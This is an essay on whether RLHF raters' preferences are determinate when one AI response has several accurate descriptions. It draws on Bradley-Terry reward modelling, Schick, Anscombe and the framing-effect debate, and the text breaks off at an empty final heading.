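# Whether human preference judgments of AI outputs are determinate when the output has several accurate descriptions

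## What is a rater asked to judge, and how can one response have several accurate descriptions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A rater, a person who judges AI responses, usually reads two responses to the same request and picks one by a stated criterion, such as helpfulness. Developers record these choices in bulk and treat each one as a possibly inaccurate report of how the rater ranks the two responses.

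A single response can have several accurate descriptions, and a rater may rank it high with one in mind and low with another. There may still be a fact about which response she prefers, either because one description is the right one to judge by or because she has a ranking that emerges once she weighs everything. Or there may be no such fact. We can call this last possibility "descriptive indeterminacy", meaning that accurate descriptions of one response support opposite verdicts and nothing settles which description counts. The term is not established in philosophy or machine learning, and the condition may turn out to be rare or nonexistent.

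### How verdicts become rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect raters' verdicts and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses to requests. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a middle step, in which developers combine the verdicts, for instance by majority vote, when several raters have judged the same response.

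RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models to imitate sample answers, and they reward models for results that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Human raters judge what a program cannot check, such as whether advice is good.

To get from verdicts to scores, developers most often use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for comparisons made in pairs:

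P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to one request. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%; if it is higher by 2, about 88%. To fit the rewards, developers search for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If three verdicts in four favour A over B and there are no other data, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, states. Adding 10 to both rewards would therefore change none of these probabilities.

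*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard derivation of this curve. Each rater has a hidden utility for each response, a number for how much she values it. When she judges, a random disturbance shifts each utility a little, and she picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula.

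So all the uncertainty comes from the disturbances. The rater has one underlying number for A and one for B, and therefore one ranking to report. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) begins its model with the assumption that each annotator has a reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that a single reward function underlies everyone's choices, then lists ways people violate it. The idea is much older than language models. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the first two assumptions that RLHF inherits are that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept the assumption as a fair approximation where one response is plainly better, but doubt it for contested or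 value-laden material.

In the formula, the hidden utility depends on the request, the response and the rater, but not on how the response is described. If a rater values the same response differently depending on how she thinks of it, then either the description must be added as an input, or someone must explain why one description is the one that matters.

### One response, several descriptions

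Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. Response A gives the salary and pension as reasons to stay, and the shares and the chance to learn as reasons to leave, but makes no recommendation. Response B recommends staying and gives reasons. Response C says only "Stay." The rater is asked which response is more helpful.

A sets out both sides. It also doesn't answer the question, because the user asked whether to leave and A contains neither a yes nor a no. Both descriptions are accurate, whereas "evasive" would be open to dispute because it implies a motive. A rater may well prefer A to B, which argues for only one side, if she is thinking of A as setting out both sides, but she may prefer B if she is thinking of A as not answering the question.

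Real rating data contain similar pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a case where someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference, and the raters split. The researchers classify the case under verbosity. In a closer match from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater scored a neutral reply about a celebrity's merits as a role model 87 and later 54, possibly because the reply can be read as balanced or as non-committal.

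Descriptions of a response can differ in several ways. An equivalent rewording is a second description that is true in exactly the same circumstances as the first. In the textbook example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate is also one with a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, response A can be described as "recommends neither leaving nor staying" or "contains no recommendation to leave or to stay". Logicians who study preference usually treat such descriptions as interchangeable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

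"Sets out both sides" and "does not answer the question" are aspect descriptions, meaning that each is true of A but describes only one feature of it. They are not a pair of this kind, because either can be true without the other. A response could set out both sides and then recommend staying, which would answer the question. Or it could discuss only the history of start-ups, which would neither answer the question nor set out both sides. Someone who judges A differently under the two descriptions is responding to different facts about A, not just to different wording.

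Philosophers draw a matching distinction between partial and total preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people choosing a design for a building may rank the designs differently for cost, sustainability and looks. Each of these rankings is a partial preference. A total, or all-things-considered, preference is a ranking reached after weighing every feature that matters to the person. A rater who likes A for its coverage and B for its recommendation may therefore just have two conflicting partial preferences, as people often do. This becomes a problem if the two do not combine into one total preference, or if how they combine depends on which feature she noticed first.

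Response C shows that an aspect description alone is not enough to determine a preference. A rater who prefers B to A because B answers the question need not prefer C to A, even though C also answers it and A does not. She may think one word of advice without a reason is worth less than a good survey of the considerations. When different features dominate different comparisons, people can even prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This cycle is one of the violations that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists, and no assignment of single scores can reproduce it.

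Descriptions also differ in generality. C can be accurately described as the word "Stay.", a one-word recommendation to stay, a recommendation to stay, or a piece of career advice. Each description follows from the one before it and covers more responses. B fits the third and fourth descriptions. On a generous reading, A also fits the fourth, which then doesn't distinguish between A, B and C.

A preference between general descriptions can also be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may prefer a dog and no cat over a cat and no dog, or, if she already has a cat, she may want a dog as well. Similarly, a rater who says she prefers an answer over a survey of both sides might be ranking B above A, or she might wish that A had ended with a recommendation. We can't infer how she ranks A against B from that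 wish.

### Four problems that resemble this one

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. It identifies five reasons why ratings go wrong: raters fail to follow instructions, the instructions leave the task unclear, the material contains too little information, the judgments rest on personal values, or the raters come from the wrong population (an AI system, say, where the developers wanted human preferences). The job example can involve any of these problems but need not, and the question of determinacy is easiest to see when none of them is present.

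Some variation in verdicts is random error, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Such errors fall on either side and tend to cancel out over many verdicts, which is how the Bradley-Terry model treats them. A verdict that depends on how the response is described varies systematically, changing only when the description changes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a paper on modelling disagreement among raters, makes the same distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

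A rater may also be uncertain because she doesn't know the facts. If she doesn't know whether the user has savings, or children to support, she cannot tell whether B's advice is sound. There may still be a right answer, and more information would help her find it. But even after reading the user's bank statements and the start-up's accounts, she could accurately describe A both as setting out both sides and as not answering the question.

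Raters also often disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the response pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They attribute most of the disagreement to matters such as length, complexity and unclear requests, and a smaller part to outright mistakes. Such disagreement doesn't imply indeterminacy, because if Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B, each may still have a definite preference. Nor does agreement prove that preferences are determinate. Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they all misread a concept in the same way, and a panel might likewise be unanimous because the same description happened to occur to everyone.

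The hardest problem to separate is that raters interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A sceptic could say that this explains the job example, because a rater is asking which response is more informative when she focuses on "sets out both sides" and which is more actionable when she focuses on "does not answer the question". On this view, defining "helpful" precisely would remove the conflict.

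Sometimes that is surely right, and then the remedy is better instructions. But consider a tighter criterion, "which response would do more to help this user decide well?" A survey of the considerations helps a person decide well, and so does a reasoned recommendation. A has the survey but lacks the recommendation, and both facts bear on the question. Call a description admissible if it is accurate and neither the criterion nor the purpose of the rating rules it out. Tightening the criterion rules out some descriptions, such as that A contains a semicolon, but it can still leave two admissible ones, one favoring A and the other counting against it.

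### What could be true or false

Suppose a careful, well-informed rater judges alone and uses one reading of "helpful". At least three claims about A and B might be determinate, meaning that the facts settle them whether or not anyone knows the answer. They are that the rater prefers A, that she would choose A, and that A is better.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. In the ordinary philosophical sense, a preference is a person's own comparative evaluation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the claim that one thing is better than another in some impersonal sense. A rater might prefer A because she enjoys a balanced essay, even though B would do this user more good.

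The relation between preference and choice is disputed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states, and some economists still treat preferences as patterns in what people choose. Their opponents reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. The second view makes it easier to describe a rater who privately prefers A but chooses B because their employer rewards decisive answers.

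In the job example, "would choose" has the advantage of calling for a set of circumstances, and once these are specified the claim may be quite definite. Perhaps the rater would choose A if she were thinking mainly of the description "sets out both sides", and B if she were thinking mainly of "does not answer the question". Both statements can be true at once. The claim that she would choose A, with no circumstances given, may be neither true nor false. The two conditional statements also don't obviously settle whether she prefers A.

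A rater's recorded verdict is always definite, but it doesn't prove that the rater had a definite preference. Some rating forms force a choice. As Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Anthropic used an 8-point scale with no midpoint for early versions of its Claude models, so every rater had to lean toward one response. Other forms let raters declare a tie.

Which of the three claims matters depends on what developers think a verdict is good for, and Coyne finds three different ideas about this in the field. On the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would. He reads OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. The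 relevant fact is then what the designers would prefer, so the question of determinacy is about their preferences rather than the rater's.

The second idea is that verdicts are evidence. Coyne distinguishes evidence about a matter of fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. "A is better" would be a claim about a matter of fact if helpfulness had a standard independent of anyone's opinion. When verdicts are evidence about a community, a rater's own preference can count as one item in a sample, but the sample is weaker evidence if some of its members have no preference.

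The third idea is authority. Raters who represent the public may have standing to decide how a system should behave, much as a legislature does. Their decision gives developers a reason to act, but it isn't evidence of anything. Coyne thinks the evidence model doesn't suit cases where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, and that authority or extension can replace it there. Under authority, developers don't need a prior fact about which response is better, but they do need the rater to have decided between A and B. That decision is rather weak if the rater would have decided the other way under an equally accurate description.

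## Do people value a thing itself or the thing under a description, and which description should count?

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for how a response is described. One could defend this by holding that a rater values the response itself, however she describes it. The philosopher Frederic Schick denied that anyone values things that way. His argument is in *Under which descriptions?* (1982), a chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982).

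Schick criticizes modern utilitarianism, which he divides into two claims. The first is that a person should always take an option whose consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. The second is that the goodness of the consequences is the sum of the utilities people assign to them. On this view, a person's utilities are numbers that represent her preferences. RLHF is not a theory of right action, but it also turns people's preferences into numbers and uses them to train a model, so a gap in the second claim could affect it too.

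### Schick's argument

Consequences are events or situations, and Schick contrasts how we sense such things with how we value them. A rose smells the same whatever we call it, but how much we value an event can depend on how it is described. Suppose Jimmy Carter had read everything Kierkegaard wrote and was the first Georgian to do so. Electing Carter would then have been the same event as electing the first Georgian to read all of Kierkegaard, but people who didn't know about his reading would still have valued the two prospects differently. Or suppose you bought the last ticket in the local lottery without knowing it was the last. Your winning and the drawing of the last ticket are one event, but you care much more about it as your winning.

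Schick concludes that people value events as they represent them to themselves. In his terms, values, like beliefs, are directed at propositions. A newspaper reader can believe that Carter won without believing that a Kierkegaard scholar won, and she can want one without wanting the other. Philosophers call this feature of mental states intensionality. Schick remarks that they had studied it closely for beliefs but ignored it for values.

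Many propositions can express the same event, as "Carter lost" and "Reagan won" both express the result of the 1980 election. This becomes a problem only when people value those propositions differently, because the sum of their values then depends on which proposition we choose.

Suppose Ann knows that Carter has read all of Kierkegaard, and assigns his election a value of 5 under either description. Ben doesn't know this, and assigns 5 to "Carter is elected" but −10 to "a man who has read all of Kierkegaard is elected". The sum of their values is 10 under the first description and −5 under the second. If the sum for the rival candidate is 2, an instruction to pick the better outcome favours Carter under the first description and his rival under the second, so the instruction is incomplete until someone specifies which description to use.

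Older utilitarians didn't have this difficulty. For Jeremy Bentham, utility was pleasure, or whatever produces it, and the pleasure an event gives people doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Rewards for results that a program can check avoid the difficulty for a similar reason, since code passes or fails its tests whatever a reader thinks of it. Schick's question arises only for methods that rely on what people prefer.

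### The answers he rejects

We could use the description under which the agent, the person who has to act, sees the consequences, but she may see them in several ways at once. We could then take the disjunction of her descriptions ("this or that"), which is the weakest proposition she is committed to, the conjunction ("this and that"), which is the strongest, or something in between. These give different sums, and Schick finds no reason to prefer any of them. For response A to the question about the start-up, the disjunction would be "sets out both sides or does not answer the question", which is also true of a blank page. The conjunction would be "sets out both sides and does not answer the question", which is at least informative about A. Schick offers no separate objection to the conjunction, and we reconsider it below.

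Deferring to the agent also fails when the agent doesn't see what she should have seen. Schick's example is the British and French appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. Suppose the politicians could have foreseen the disaster but didn't. We might describe it as a war that engulfed Europe, or as the collapse of the peace arranged at Versailles, which most people cared about much less. We can't use the politicians' own view of the disaster to choose between these descriptions, since they had none. It doesn't help to ask how they would have seen it if they had foreseen it, because they might have foreseen it in any number of ways.

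Deferring to someone else, such as the people affected or a neutral party like the Pope or the Dalai Lama, may not help, because they may also fail to foresee things. Schick also thinks it arbitrary to judge one person from another's perspective. If we believe theirs is the right perspective, we already have a view about which descriptions are right and don't need them. The charge of arbitrariness is weaker for ratings. If the criterion is "which response is more helpful to this user?", we have a reason to care how this user sees A. Even so, the user may see A in both ways or may not have thought about it.

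A more ambitious proposal is to use whichever kind of description would bring the most benefit if the agent, or everyone, used it regularly. But to find out which kind that is, we have to add up the values people set on the results of using it, which means choosing how to describe those results. The same question then arises about that choice, and so on without end. Schick calls this regress "tortoising", after the story that the earth rests on a tortoise, which stands on another tortoise, and so on. We could stop after several steps, but we would have no more reason to stop there than at the first.

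Developers could easily face this regress. Suppose they try two sets of instructions, one telling raters to think of responses as surveys of the considerations and the other as answers, and keep the set that produces the better model. They then have to judge which model is better, and a model's behaviour also has several descriptions. The regress stops if, at some level, all the admissible descriptions support the same verdict. For example, if one model gives false medical advice and the other doesn't, developers hardly need to settle how to describe the difference. Schick doesn't consider this way out, and nothing guarantees that the descriptions will agree at any level.

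He considers giving up consequences altogether and valuing the options directly, but the same problem comes back. E. M. Forster asked what he would do if he had to betray either his friend or his country. A patriot might say the real question was whether to betray his country, while someone else might say it was whether to betray his friend. People may value the same act differently under the two descriptions.

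The chapter's most realistic case is the allocation of artificial kidneys when far more patients needed them than there were machines. Britain gave them to the people most likely to benefit, which excluded poor medical risks and sometimes those unlikely to keep to the required diet. In effect the machines went to the middle-aged and well-to-do. Italy treated patients first come, first served. Professor Giovanetti of Pisa, who had devised the diet, said the British policy would violate "all humane principles". Schick suggests that the sum of people's values might favour the British policy if we describe the options by how far they promote recovery, but the Italian one if we describe them by whether they treat the sick equally. He also wonders whether each country was considering only half of the situation.

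Schick ends by comparing the problem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. A marble is "bleen" if it is drawn before January 1 and is blue, or is drawn after that date and is green. If a hundred marbles drawn before January 1 are all blue, they are also all bleen. By the same reasoning, we could predict that the next marble will be blue or that it will be bleen, which after January 1 would mean green. We reject "bleen" because it is obviously strange, even if it is hard to say what makes it improper. "Most likely to recover" and "first come, first served" aren't strange. Schick says that in ethics we therefore often have to find out which descriptions are proper as well as explain what makes them so, but he does neither.

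### A rater who has read the whole response

This argument is hard to apply to raters. In the 1982 chapter, Schick holds that people can value two descriptions of one event differently only if they don't know that the descriptions express the same event. Ben's numbers differ because he has never heard about Carter's reading habits. A rater, however, has the whole response in front of her. If she knows that the response both sets out the two sides and doesn't answer the question, then on Schick's account she can't value it differently under those two descriptions, and his argument gives us no reason to doubt that her judgment is determinate.

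The limit is quite plausible for aspect descriptions, since each of them is true of many possible responses. Suppose a rater would give 9 points out of 10 to a response that surveys both sides and makes a recommendation, 5 to a survey without a recommendation, 6 to a reasoned recommendation without a survey, and 1 to a response with neither. Response B gets 6. If she knows only that A sets out both sides, and thinks it as likely as not that A also makes a recommendation, A is worth 7 to her on average, so she prefers A. If she knows only that A doesn't answer the question, and so makes no recommendation, and thinks it as likely as not that A contains a survey, A is worth 3 on average, so she prefers B. When she reads A, she finds a survey without a recommendation and gives it 5, so she still prefers B. Her ranking depended on the description because she had to guess the missing facts, and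 there was never any conflict in what she values.

Isaac Levi makes a related point in another chapter of the Sen and Williams collection. He imagines two people who may each read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* or not. One of them values neither reading it at 4, being the only reader at 3, the other being the only reader at 2, and both reading it at 1. Whatever the other person does, he is better off not reading. Yet if he is nearly certain that the other will read the book if he doesn't and won't if he does, he should compare 3 with 2, and he will prefer to read it. His preference between "I read it" and "I don't" changes with his beliefs, even though his values for the four complete outcomes stay the same, because each of those descriptions leaves open whether the other person reads the book.

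On this account, the job example is a case of ordinary ignorance, which careful reading would fix. That will be true of some real verdicts, since a rater who skims a thousand words may well notice the survey and miss the lack of a recommendation.

Even a rater who reads carefully can be ignorant of a response's effects, because they aren't on the page. She has to consider them if the criterion is "which response would do more to help this user decide well?" Suppose the user reads A and puts off her decision for a month. Someone could accurately describe the result as taking time to think or as letting the offer lapse. A rater who hasn't foreseen the delay has no view of it under either description, so she is in the same position as the politicians in the 1930s.

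Schick seems to have changed his mind about whether the limit is right. In *Understanding Action*, Schick (1991) added a third factor to the usual theory that people act on their beliefs and desires, which is how they understand their situation. The book's introduction opens with a story from George Orwell about the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot. He wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow-creature.

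Orwell surely still knew that the man was on the other side. If so, he knew that the Fascist and the fellow-creature were one person, and his attitude to shooting still depended on which of these he saw. That doesn't fit the 1982 limit. A defender of the limit could reply that Orwell's preference changed because he learned something he hadn't expected, that his target was half-dressed and running. The story alone doesn't rule this out. Schick states the later view more explicitly in a 1992 article, at least as Mamou reads it in a paper defending the principle that an option's value should not depend on how someone represents it. On that reading, a person can "knowingly and rationally" see one option under several perspectives and evaluate it differently under each.

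Only this later view supports the case that matters most for raters, in which someone has read A carefully, knows that both descriptions are true of it, and still ranks it above B under one description and below B under the other. If this can happen, developers have a reason to look for a rule that picks one description, whether or not the rater is making a mistake.

### Rules for picking a description

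Elizabeth Anscombe had worked on a similar problem about actions. In *Intention* (1957) she describes a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside. All four descriptions are true of one action. The descriptions under which he acts intentionally have a special standing, and we find them by asking him why he is doing it. He pumps to fill the tank, and he fills the tank to poison the people. He may also be making the pump click, but that is not part of his reasons.

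We could put the same question to a rater. If she says she chose A because it sets out both sides, we learn which description she judged by, but not whether she should have judged by it. Anscombe's test identifies only what a person is doing on purpose. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe objected to Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will the principle of one's action as a law for everyone. She argued that the test is useless without a rule for which descriptions of the action are relevant. A person who lies to save a life might be acting on a principle about lying or on a principle about lying to save lives.

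In *Under a Description* (1979), Anscombe also warned against treating an action under a description as an extra object alongside the action. Her warning applies to response A. A developer who gives "A as a survey" one score and "A as a failure to answer" another has scored one text twice, and still has to decide how to score it.

Perhaps the most specific description should count. Antonin Scalia proposed a similar rule for American constitutional law in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Michael was very probably the biological father of a girl whose mother was married to Gerald, but California law presumed that Gerald was the father. Whether the Constitution protected Michael's claim depended partly on whether American tradition did, and the answer to that depended on how one described the claim. Tradition strongly protects the rights of parents, but Scalia found no tradition of protecting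 the rights of a man who fathers a child with another man's wife. In a footnote, he argued that judges should use the most specific description of a right for which they can find a relevant tradition either protecting or denying it. Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy joined the rest of his opinion but not the footnote.

The legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Michael Dorf objected in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights* (1990) that specificity isn't a single scale. One can make a description of Michael more specific by adding that the child's mother was married to someone else, or by adding that Michael had lived with the child and treated her as his daughter. These additions point in different directions, and the instruction to be specific doesn't determine which one to make.

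Scalia's rule does work for Response C, the single word "Stay." Its descriptions can be ordered from general to specific, from "a piece of career advice" down to the word itself, and the rule sensibly picks the most specific, which still distinguishes C from B. But two of Response A's descriptions, "sets out both sides" and "does not answer the question", can't be ordered this way, because neither is more specific than the other. If we add detail to both until they match, we get the full text of A. That text includes every detail, even the presence of a semicolon, but the rater still can't tell from it which details matter.

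A better candidate is the description most relevant to the user's purpose. Suppose the user had added that she must reply to the start-up by noon and just wants to know which way to go. Then A's failure to answer counts for much more than its coverage, and the rule favours B. If she had instead written that she would make up her own mind next month and wanted to be sure she hadn't overlooked anything, the rule would favour A. In both cases the rule gives an answer, and its reason comes from the criterion of helpfulness.

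It gives no answer when the purpose, like the response, can be described in several ways. The user in the original example asks only whether to leave her job. She might want a decision or help in making one, and she may not have distinguished the two. If we say that her purpose is to decide well, both the survey and the missing recommendation are relevant. Similarly, in the kidney case, everyone could agree that the machines were for treating the sick and still disagree about whether that meant saving as many patients as possible or giving each an equal claim. A developer could stipulate the purpose in advance, for instance with a rubric, a written list of features to check, but then the developer is choosing the purpose rather than finding it in the request.

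That leaves the fullest description, which is Schick's conjunction restricted to whatever is admissible. It would state that A sets out both sides, doesn't answer the question, and gives accurate figures for the pension, along with every other feature that bears on helpfulness. Schick asked why we should prefer the conjunction to the disjunction or to something in between, and the scores above suggest a reason. The rater who gave A a 7 when she knew only that it sets out both sides would revise her score on learning that it makes no recommendation, and she would have no similar reason to go back to 7 afterward. Whichever features she likes, a judgment based on the fullest description can't be corrected in this way, because she has no relevant features left to learn about.

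So the rule settles every case in which the conflict comes from ignorance, and for the rater with those scores it ranks B over A. But it can rank them only because the example assigned a score to each complete combination of features. "Sets out both sides but doesn't answer the question" and "doesn't answer the question but sets out both sides" state the same two facts, and a rater can know that both are true of A without knowing how much a missing recommendation should count against a good survey. Giovanetti and the British doctors could presumably have agreed on a complete description of the two kidney policies, but they would still have disagreed about whether a patient's chance of recovery was a proper reason for giving him a machine.

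## Is it a mistake to rank the same thing differently under two descriptions?

Suppose a rater knows that two descriptions of response A are both true, but ranks A above B under one and below B under the other. Most decision theorists would say she is making a mistake, because they accept a principle called invariance, or extensionality, which requires a person to rank the same options the same way under every description.

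### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that people violate invariance comes from a 1981 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 people read that under the first programme "400 people will die", while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

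If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, so both groups apparently faced the same choice. Nobody saw both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain result under one wording and the gamble under the other.

Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same thing differently changes people's judgment of it. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could account for both how people choose and how they ought to choose. Framing effects are so common that a theory of how people choose has to allow for them, but a theory of how people ought to choose can't, because invariance, the principle that preferences shouldn't depend on how the options are described, is "normatively indispensable".

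This is appealing because the wording doesn't change how many people live, so it would be strange to let it decide which programme to adopt. But "200 saved" and "400 dead" are meant to be equivalent rewordings, while the two descriptions of A are aspect descriptions. The disease problem is therefore evidence against our rater only if invariance also covers descriptions that a person merely knows to be true of the same thing.

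### Do the two wordings say the same thing?

Even the wordings in the disease problem may not be equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that invariance is a sound rule only if people's preferences are complete and the descriptions don't "leak" different information that bears on the choice. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

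Leakage can happen because the speaker chose one description when either was available. In earlier experiments by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started out full. Someone who hears "half empty" therefore has some reason to think the glass used to contain more, although the words don't literally mean that. Levy (2022) argues in *Framing provides reasons* that a frame can amount to implicit testimony. If a surgeon says that 90% of people survive an operation, for example, the patient might reasonably infer a recommendation that she wouldn't infer from "10% die".

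The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the two wordings have the same literal meaning. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, just as a person with thirty dollars can truthfully say she has twenty. Read the same way, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will. The first programme then saves 200 or more people under one wording and 200 or fewer under the other, so it makes sense to prefer it under the first. In experiments Mandel published in 2014, the framing effect disappeared when the options included the word "exactly" and returned when they included "at least". Most people also reported understanding the standard wording as "at least".

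This result is disputed, since Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added "exactly" to the problem and still found a framing effect. But if Mandel is right, much of the evidence for human irrationality is in doubt. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) argues that when two frames aren't equivalent, we can't validly draw conclusions about framing effects, or therefore about rationality. In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) suggests another defence of the people in many of the classic experiments: different wordings may bring in different moral reasons. Perhaps "saved" makes people think about whom they can rescue, and "die" about whom they would be abandoning.

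Leakage and testimony can't excuse a rater who comes up with the descriptions herself. Sher and McKenzie distinguish the descriptive frame, which is the wording someone receives, from the conceptual frame, which is how she thinks of the options. If the instructions called A "balanced", she could take that as a hint about what the developers want. But usually she just reads A and notices that it covers both sides. No speaker chose that description, so she can't learn anything from the choice. If it is reasonable for her to rank A differently under two descriptions, the reason can't be that she has different information each time.

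### Agamemnon's two preferences

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that ranking the same outcome differently under two descriptions can be reasonable for people who know that both describe the same outcome. He doesn't defend the people in the classic experiments, who usually fail to notice that the options are equivalent and tend to change their answers once someone tells them.

Let F1(o) and F2(o) be two ways of framing an outcome o. A person might prefer F1(o) to some alternative X, and X to F2(o), while knowing that both frame the same outcome. Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical" and claims they are sometimes rational.

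His main example is from Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but there is no wind. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis is displeased and that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to her. Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, and Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

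Bermúdez denies that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical, though they look it. Someone with cyclical preferences would always rather have something other than what she picks. He thinks people always choose between framed outcomes, since nobody can consider an outcome without conceiving of it in some way. On this view, Agamemnon is ranking three different things, with obedience first, failing the fleet second and murder last. That ranking has no cycle, but he can't obey without committing murder.

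Schick's 1982 chapter allowed a person to value the same thing differently under two descriptions only through ignorance. Agamemnon isn't ignorant, so Bermúdez needs another reason to think that Agamemnon's preferences are rational.

Bermúdez argues that ranking the same thing differently under two descriptions can be rational, because we prefer things for reasons and reasons depend on frames. Agamemnon may hardly notice his duty to the fleet when he thinks of sacrificing his daughter as murder, but he may lose sight of what he owes her when he thinks of it as obedience. Anyone deliberating well about such a complicated situation should be open to every relevant reason, and so should look at it through more than one frame. If they then have a different preference under each frame, Bermúdez says those preferences are rational because the process that produced them was.

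He does require that the frames not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. The two descriptions of A meet these conditions. A rater could say that she has thought about the matter properly and prefers a survey of both sides to a one-sided recommendation, and a one-sided recommendation to a failure to answer.

But good deliberation can stop too early, and this is the critics' main complaint about Agamemnon. A detective should take the evidence against each of two suspects seriously, but she hasn't finished her work if she believes that each acted alone.

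### Are these preferences yet?

Guala (2022), in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations*, argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences with the reasons, desires and emotions that go into them. To form a rational preference, a person has to identify her reasons and then weigh them coherently. Bermúdez's other literary example is Macbeth, who wants to take the throne and doesn't want to murder the king, although he knows he would be doing both. Macbeth has both wishes, but on Guala's view he has a preference only once he has worked out how they compare.

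Bermúdez draws on a 1975 experiment in which Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker offered children a small treat immediately or a bigger one if they waited. Children who thought of the marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" waited 13 minutes on average, while those who thought of them as "yummy and chewy" waited 5. The children presumably knew they were looking at marshmallows the whole time, so a description can change how much someone wants something right in front of her. But a change in desire may not be a change in preference, since a child who gave in after 5 minutes might have preferred the bigger treat throughout and been unable to resist the smaller one.

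Bermúdez agrees with Guala that reasons, desires and emotions vary with the frame, but he argues that a person can't always combine them into a preference that is independent of any frame, because some reasons lose their force when she steps back from the frame. He says she can then have more than one ranking that takes everything into account as far as possible, since some of the considerations "cannot be considered together".

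The reply is partly right, since a father who could calmly weigh the killing of his daughter as one drawback among several would seem not to grasp what he was doing. But Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, points out that it doesn't establish Bermúdez's conclusion. If a reason has force only inside a frame, it might just be unable to contribute to preferences, which could still be about outcomes as such. Dohrn also finds it unclear whether Bermúdez means that these reasons do stop moving people or that people would be wrong to let them go. A reason that fades on calm reflection may never have been very good. And by Guala's standard, a ranking takes all things into account only if the person has considered them together.

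In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) think the confusion lies instead in Bermúdez's treating partial preferences, which are about aspects of an outcome, as preferences about the whole outcome. A rater can give A credit for its coverage and mark it down for making no recommendation. A frame may lead her to weigh these differently, but she still has one preference about A as a whole.

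They allow an exception for cases where a frame changes how a person perceives an aspect and its effect can't be broken down into separate trade-offs. The job example could easily be one of these cases. The lack of a recommendation may strike our rater as tactful restraint if she thinks of A as a survey, since surveys don't usually tell people what to do, but as a serious flaw if she thinks of A as an answer. She can't decide by weighing coverage against the omission, because how bad the omission seems depends on what she takes A to be.

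### Other things being equal

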